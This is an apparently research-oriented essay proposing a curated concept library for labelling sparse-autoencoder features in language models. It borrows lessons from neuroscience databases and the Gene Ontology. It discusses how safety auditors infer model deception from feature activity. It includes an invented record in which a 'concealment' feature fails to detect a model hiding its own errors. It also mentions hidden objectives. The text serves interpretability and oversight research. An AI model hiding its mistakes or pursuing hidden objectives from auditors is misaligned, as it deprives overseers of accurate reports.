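Region A responds to working memory more reliably, but activity in region B is much better evidence of it. The anterior insula, deep in the side of the brain, is like region A, because studies have linked it to pain, empathy, noticing errors, sustained attention and working memory, among other things.

An auditor who concludes that a model is deceiving someone because a "deception" feature fired is making a reverse inference. To judge that inference, the auditor needs to know how often the feature fires both with and without deception.

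Neuroscientists could estimate such base rates only by combining many experiments. Curators of the BrainMap database entered more than 100,000 locations of brain activity from over 2,600 studies, but they could not keep up with new papers. A later project, Neurosynth, used software to extract locations and key words from more than 10,000 studies. The software makes many mistakes on individual papers and cannot reliably tell whether activity rose or fell. Neurosynth still covered enough studies for researchers to show that nearly every kind of task activates the anterior insula, and that this region is most strongly linked to switching between tasks and holding back a response.

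### The Cognitive Atlas

Neurosynth takes its terms from the words in papers, and psychologists use the same words for different things. Poldrack and Yarkoni quote four definitions of "working memory" from recent papers. They also found more than 1,800 papers with the phrase "working memory task" in the title or abstract, although it is often unclear whether the task isolates a working memory process.

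Poldrack leads the Cognitive Atlas, an ontology of mental processes modelled on the Gene Ontology. *The cognitive atlas* (2011) introduced it as an open, collaborative project. The atlas separates mental concepts, which nobody can observe directly, from the tasks psychologists use to measure them. A "measured by" relation connects a concept to a comparison between two conditions of a task, rather than to the whole task. For example, comparing how people remember similar-sounding and different-sounding items might measure a short-term store for sounds. Users can record objections to a definition or relation.

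The atlas describes more than 800 concepts and 700 tasks, according to *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images*, which used its concepts to label brain maps from an online collection. *Mapping cerebral blood perfusion and its links to multi-scale brain organization* compared blood flow with a set of mental functions. Neurosynth offered 1,334 terms, and the researchers used the atlas to narrow these to 124 so that they would not be picking terms to suit themselves.

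These achievements are useful but modest. The atlas has not established what the parts of the mind are, and Poldrack and Yarkoni doubt that the question has a single right answer. They argue that an ontology is still worth having because it can show whether two researchers disagree about the mind or only about what a word means.

*Apples and oranges* argues that a cognitive ontology should start from the details of tasks. Researchers can dispute which mental process a task measures, but not which pictures or instructions the participants received. A concept library could likewise store the test texts and interventions behind every annotation. If curators later changed their minds about an annotation's term, they could reinterpret the results without repeating the experiments.

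### Frameworks from experts and from data

In psychiatry, experts drew up a hierarchy of mental functions called the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) to guide research. Neuroscientists later used software to derive an alternative framework of six domains from nearly 20,000 brain-imaging articles. Its links between brain structures and mental functions held up better than RDoC's in articles not used to derive it.

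*A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework* (Quah, Jo and colleagues) cites concerns that RDoC's categories are too broad to match brain circuits. *Refining RDoC Using Individual-Level Task fMRI Factor Models* (Quah, Pirzada and colleagues) adds that RDoC's hierarchy remains largely unvalidated against data from individuals, more than a decade after its introduction.

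This favours starting from data, but the data were published articles, so the derived framework also reflects what neuroscientists had chosen to study. Poldrack and Yarkoni warn that the groups that best summarise brain activity will almost certainly not match the concepts people use. For example, no single region or network is likely to correspond to working memory. They expect a purely top-down approach to fail too, because psychologists rarely agree on what their terms mean.

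### Four designs

A concept library could follow either approach, combine them, or do without a hierarchy:

| Design | What goes in | Who decides | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full curated hierarchy | Terms and links written in advance | Experts | It omits what nobody thought of, and the model may not share its categories |
| Derived hierarchy, named afterwards | Groups of units found by software | The algorithm, then whoever names the groups | The groups change with the SAE and settings, and a name may not fit |
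| Fixed top level, discovered lower levels | A few general terms, plus groups found in models | Experts at the top, data below | A mistake at the top affects everything under it, and lower terms may fit only one model |
| Registry without a hierarchy | Identifiers, labels and evidence | Whoever submits an annotation | Nobody can reliably count or search by category |

*TaxoSAE* shows how well the first design can work. It reserves an SAE entry for each term in a small taxonomy and trains the general entries to fire whenever a more specific one does. In one test, the SAE had learned an entry for honeybees but none for beetles, and questions about beetles still activated the "insect" entry. When the researchers suppressed a concept, the model answered at most 2% of questions about it correctly, while accuracy on other concepts stayed at 91% or above.

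But the researchers had first fine-tuned the language model on every fact and every "is a" link in the taxonomy. The experiment therefore shows that an SAE can expose a hierarchy the model was taught. A model trained in the ordinary way might not organise its knowledge as the experts would.

For the second design, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses an SAE to sort sentences from models' written reasoning into groups. For each group, a language model reads the 100 sentences that most strongly activate the group's feature and 100 random ones from the same group, then names the kind of reasoning they share. The random sentences make it harder to choose a name that fits only extreme cases. Since the SAE forms the groups, human expectations enter mainly through the names.

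Software can also derive a hierarchy from labels alone. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, had GPT-5 mini label 36,864 features from SmolLM2, a small language model. Their software then arranged the features by similarity of meaning at several levels of detail. This makes browsing easier, and it revealed a rare feature for dashes inside a large cluster about punctuation. But the software uses only the labels, so it reproduces their mistakes. A category called "Programming, glyphs, and emojis" contains a feature whose label mentions file extensions but also the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal".

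Grandien and colleagues suggest the third design as a promising direction but have not tested it. It fits the evidence that SAEs mostly learn shallow hierarchies. For a language model, the fixed part could begin with three aspects: what a unit responds to, what it adds to the output, and which larger computation it belongs to. Under the first, separate branches could cover the topic of a text and the state of the model producing it. Researchers would draw the lower terms from groups of units they find.

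The Gene Ontology arrived at a similar mixture more gradually. For many years it grew from the bottom up, as curators requested terms. Aleksander and colleagues report that over the last five years the consortium has put more effort into reviewing whole branches from the top down.

A registry leaves the least room for error, but it can still prevent a lot of confusion. Poldrack and Yarkoni give the example of a protein that some papers call "DARPP-32" and others "protein phosphatase 1 regulatory subunit 1B". Anyone can use its number in the UniProt database to confirm that it is the same protein. Neuronpedia's links already identify SAE features in this way. *ConceptTracer* (2026) notes that Neuronpedia centres on such features and on concepts found without supervision, whereas researchers may also want to study neurons and concepts they have defined in advance. A fuller registry would cover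 both features and neurons and store the evidence for each label. It still wouldn't help an auditor monitoring "fraud" to find the feature for insurance fraud.

These designs can be built in stages. A sensible order would be the registry first, then a small fixed top level, then lower terms only as evidence for them accumulates. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* required each term to occur in several studies in its database so that its conclusions would generalise. A library could similarly require units in at least two independently trained SAEs or models to pass a term's test. Terms that fit only one model should stay in the library as provisional, since a hidden objective may well exist in only one model.

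### Rules adapted from biology

Whichever design the builders choose, they can adopt repairs that biologists worked out after problems had appeared:

| Rule | In a concept library | Problem it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence codes | Every annotation states what kind of test supports it | Weak or circular evidence that looks strong |
| "Examined, function unknown" | Curators record tests that found nothing | Confusing neglect with a negative result |
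| Negative annotations | Curators record that a unit failed a test its label suggests it would pass | Labels that promise too much |
| Dated releases | The library archives every version, and papers cite the one they used | Results that nobody can reproduce |
| Retirement of terms | A bad term keeps its identifier but goes out of use | Permanent mistakes |
| Inequality audits | Each release reports how information is spread across units | Detailed labels for a few favourites |
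| Random sampling | Researchers choose some units for study by lot | Studying only what is easy or familiar |

The evidence codes should separate labels based only on activating text from those that passed a test on new text, on paired texts or in an intervention. Labels inherited from a base model or copied from an unrelated model need their own codes. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in automatic-labelling scores to choices in the pipeline, so the record should also name the exact SAE, the labelling model, its instructions, the source of the excerpts and the scoring method.

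A library should retire terms carefully. Since 2022, the Gene Ontology's editors have retired redundant terms instead of merging them, so anyone reading an old analysis can see what happened to each term. Deciding which terms to retire is harder. Poldrack and Yarkoni know of no general rule for telling a psychological concept that is no longer useful from one that is still useful but matches nothing in the brain. "Deception" could turn out to be a useful concept that matches no unit in a model. The library should then keep the term for describing behaviour and record that searches for a matching unit failed.

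*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) offers a good example of how to sample at random. The researchers drew 1,000 features at random from each SAE's whole dictionary. For each feature, a judge who did not know which SAE it came from read ten excerpts that strongly activated it, each from a different document. A feature passed if one stable concept explained at least six of the excerpts and no surface pattern, such as a fixed phrase, was enough to explain them. The pass rate was 17.2% for a common type of SAE and 34.8% for an SAE designed to work on chunks of text instead of single tokens.

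The total includes the failures, so these figures describe the whole dictionary to within about three percentage points. A library would use the same sampling method but would need a different pass mark, because a feature for a fixed phrase is worth recording if it is labelled as one.

### A sample record

Here is a complete record for an invented feature in an invented model called Heron 2:

| Field | Entry |
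|---|---|
| Unit | Feature 20417 of the SAE "Heron-18-A", which has 32,768 features |
| Model and location | Heron 2, version of 3 March 2026, layer 18 |
| Stability | Reappeared in 17 of 20 SAEs trained with other seeds |
| Reason for study | Drawn at random on 1 June 2026 |
| Free-text label | "Someone hides a fact from a person in charge" |
| **Annotation 1** | Responds to "concealment" (LIB:0412), a subtype of "deception" (LIB:0400) |
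| Evidence: paired texts | Fired on 164 of 200 texts about concealment, and on 12 of 200 versions rewritten to remove it |
| Evidence: ordinary text | Fired on 10 of 2,000 random passages without concealment |
| **Annotation 2** | NOT active during "concealment by the model" (LIB:0977) |
| Evidence: model's own behaviour | Fired in 3 of 100 replies that hid an error and 4 of 100 that admitted one |
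| **Annotation 3** | Effect on output: examined, function unknown |
| Evidence: intervention | Switching the feature off, or strengthening it within its natural range, had no measurable effect on 500 prompts |
| Labelling | Model A, instructions version 7, 40 excerpts of varying strength from web text |
| Testing | Model B on text from other sources; two human curators checked the results |
| Disagreement | One curator rejects the link from "concealment" to "deception", because keeping a secret need not deceive anyone |
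| History | Annotated 12 June 2026; reviewed 2 July 2026; first included in release 2026-09 |

The first annotation has two kinds of evidence because they support different reverse inferences. Suppose 1% of the passages in an archive are about concealment. The feature fires on 82% of those and on 0.5% of ordinary passages without it, so the probability that a passage is about concealment when the feature fires is:

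(0.01 × 0.82) / (0.01 × 0.82 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 0.62

If the archive consisted of reports to managers, most of its passages might resemble the rewritten texts, on which the feature fired 6% of the time. The same calculation would then give only 12%, a difference that a single accuracy score would not show.

The second annotation matters most to a safety auditor. Someone who saw only the label might use the feature to detect when a model is hiding its mistakes, but the feature is no more active when the model hides them than when it admits them.

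The third differs slightly from the Gene Ontology's "no data" code, which indicates a search of the literature. Here the curators ran experiments, and the record lists them so that later researchers can try something new.

The record should also include the objection to the link. If the editors later agree with the objection, they can remove the link, and the feature will no longer count towards "deception" in an enrichment analysis. The evidence about concealment would still be valid.

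### Cost and AI curators

Experts have built the Gene Ontology over more than 25 years. In the three years to July 2025, its curators drew new experimental annotations from about 15,000 papers. Labelling model internals that way would take too much labour. At ten minutes per feature, a person working 1,800 hours a year would need about 24 years to label a single SAE with 262,000 features, even without running any experiments. The same person could examine a random sample of 1,000 features in about a month.

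AI curators will therefore have to do most of the work, as they already do in some research. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) publishes its instructions to a language model for describing each feature in a sentence and grouping similar features. In these instructions, activating text is "the gold standard" for interpretation, and the words that a feature promotes in the output serve only to confirm its meaning. If a library used the same approach, every record would have a familiar weakness, too little attention to the feature's effects. It would be better to have one AI curator describe what a feature responds to and another, working separately, describe its effects.

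Biologists' experience with AI curators is mixed. Only the more expert Gene Ontology curators noticed the subtle errors in AI-written definitions, though the models that wrote them predate today's reasoning models. According to Aleksander and colleagues, the consortium has since deployed an AI agent that researches and drafts terms, and was still evaluating the results in late 2025. The agent works with validation software, which can detect formal errors such as a broken link, but not a formally correct definition that describes the wrong thing.

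More capable models will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. Editors should therefore measure what share of mistakes their reviewers catch. They can do this by planting errors, as Jones and colleagues did to estimate error rates in the Gene Ontology. Suppose an editor adds 50 subtly wrong definitions, and the reviewers catch 30 of them along with 60 real mistakes. If real mistakes are about as hard to spot as planted ones, the reviewers catch about 60% of them, so there were probably about 100 real mistakes, of which 40 remain. An editor could run the test separately for each subject and assign experts to the subjects where reviewers miss the most.

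Volunteers might also help. Neuroscientists set up a website, Brainspell, where people could correct Neurosynth's automatic entries, which takes much less effort than writing entries from scratch. Poldrack and Yarkoni thought it was still difficult to motivate researchers to take part. Journals could encourage them by asking anyone who publishes a claim about a feature to submit a record for it.

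### Models change too fast

Most annotations of individual features will soon be obsolete because companies replace their models every few months. Biologists did not have this problem when they annotated genomes. The terms and tests can last much longer. Once someone has written 200 pairs of texts about concealment, researchers can run them on each new model automatically. Fine-tuned versions of a model also keep its neurons, so curators can retest the old annotations instead of starting again.

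Some findings may carry over even between models that share no units. Hu and colleagues cite research in which circuits carried out relatively consistent algorithms across training and model size, although their components changed. A record of how a model performs a task might therefore stay useful longer than a record of which features it uses.

This reply depends on automation, because if testing a model took longer than the model stayed in use, the library would describe only retired models. Auditors would also need access to a model before its release, because a record published afterwards would come too late to influence the decision to release it.

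### Standardising now would freeze mistakes

RDoC's categories guided psychiatric research for over a decade while their hierarchy went largely untested. When a framework guides research, people collect data that fit its categories, which makes its mistakes harder to see. A library that introduced "deception" as a single category too early could have the same effect on safety research.

Identifiers offer some protection, since they let the Gene Ontology's editors rename, redefine or retire a term without breaking the records that refer to it. The Cognitive Atlas has another safeguard, which is to record disagreement alongside definitions. For concepts with no human word, a library could use a provisional identifier with examples until someone finds a good name.

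These methods only work if editors have the time and authority to remove entries. A standard funded for its launch but not its upkeep would probably leave mistakes in place, as the critics expect. Keeping the fixed part small reduces this risk, and so does choosing some units at random, which can reveal activity that the existing categories do not cover.

### Free-text search may be enough

Free-text search is often enough for finding a few candidate features to test, and it takes far less work than building an ontology. If someone searches for "coffee", a search engine that matches by meaning will also find features labelled "espresso" and "café culture".

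Search works less well for counting. If a search for "deception" returns 40 features with a strict similarity threshold and 300 with a looser one, an enrichment analysis could give opposite results depending on the threshold. Marcílio-Jr and Eler call current ways of exploring features "local and query-driven", meaning that they help to check a particular idea but give little sense of the whole. An auditor also can't tell from a search whether a concept is absent, untested or described in unexpected words.

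A language model could sort all the labels into any categories a researcher wants, whenever they are needed, which would solve much of the counting problem. But to repeat the analysis on another model, the researcher would have to save the category definitions, the instructions and the version of the language model. If other teams used the same definitions, they would have a small shared vocabulary. Because the language model would be sorting only the labels, researchers would still have to test the unit itself to find out whether its label was wrong.
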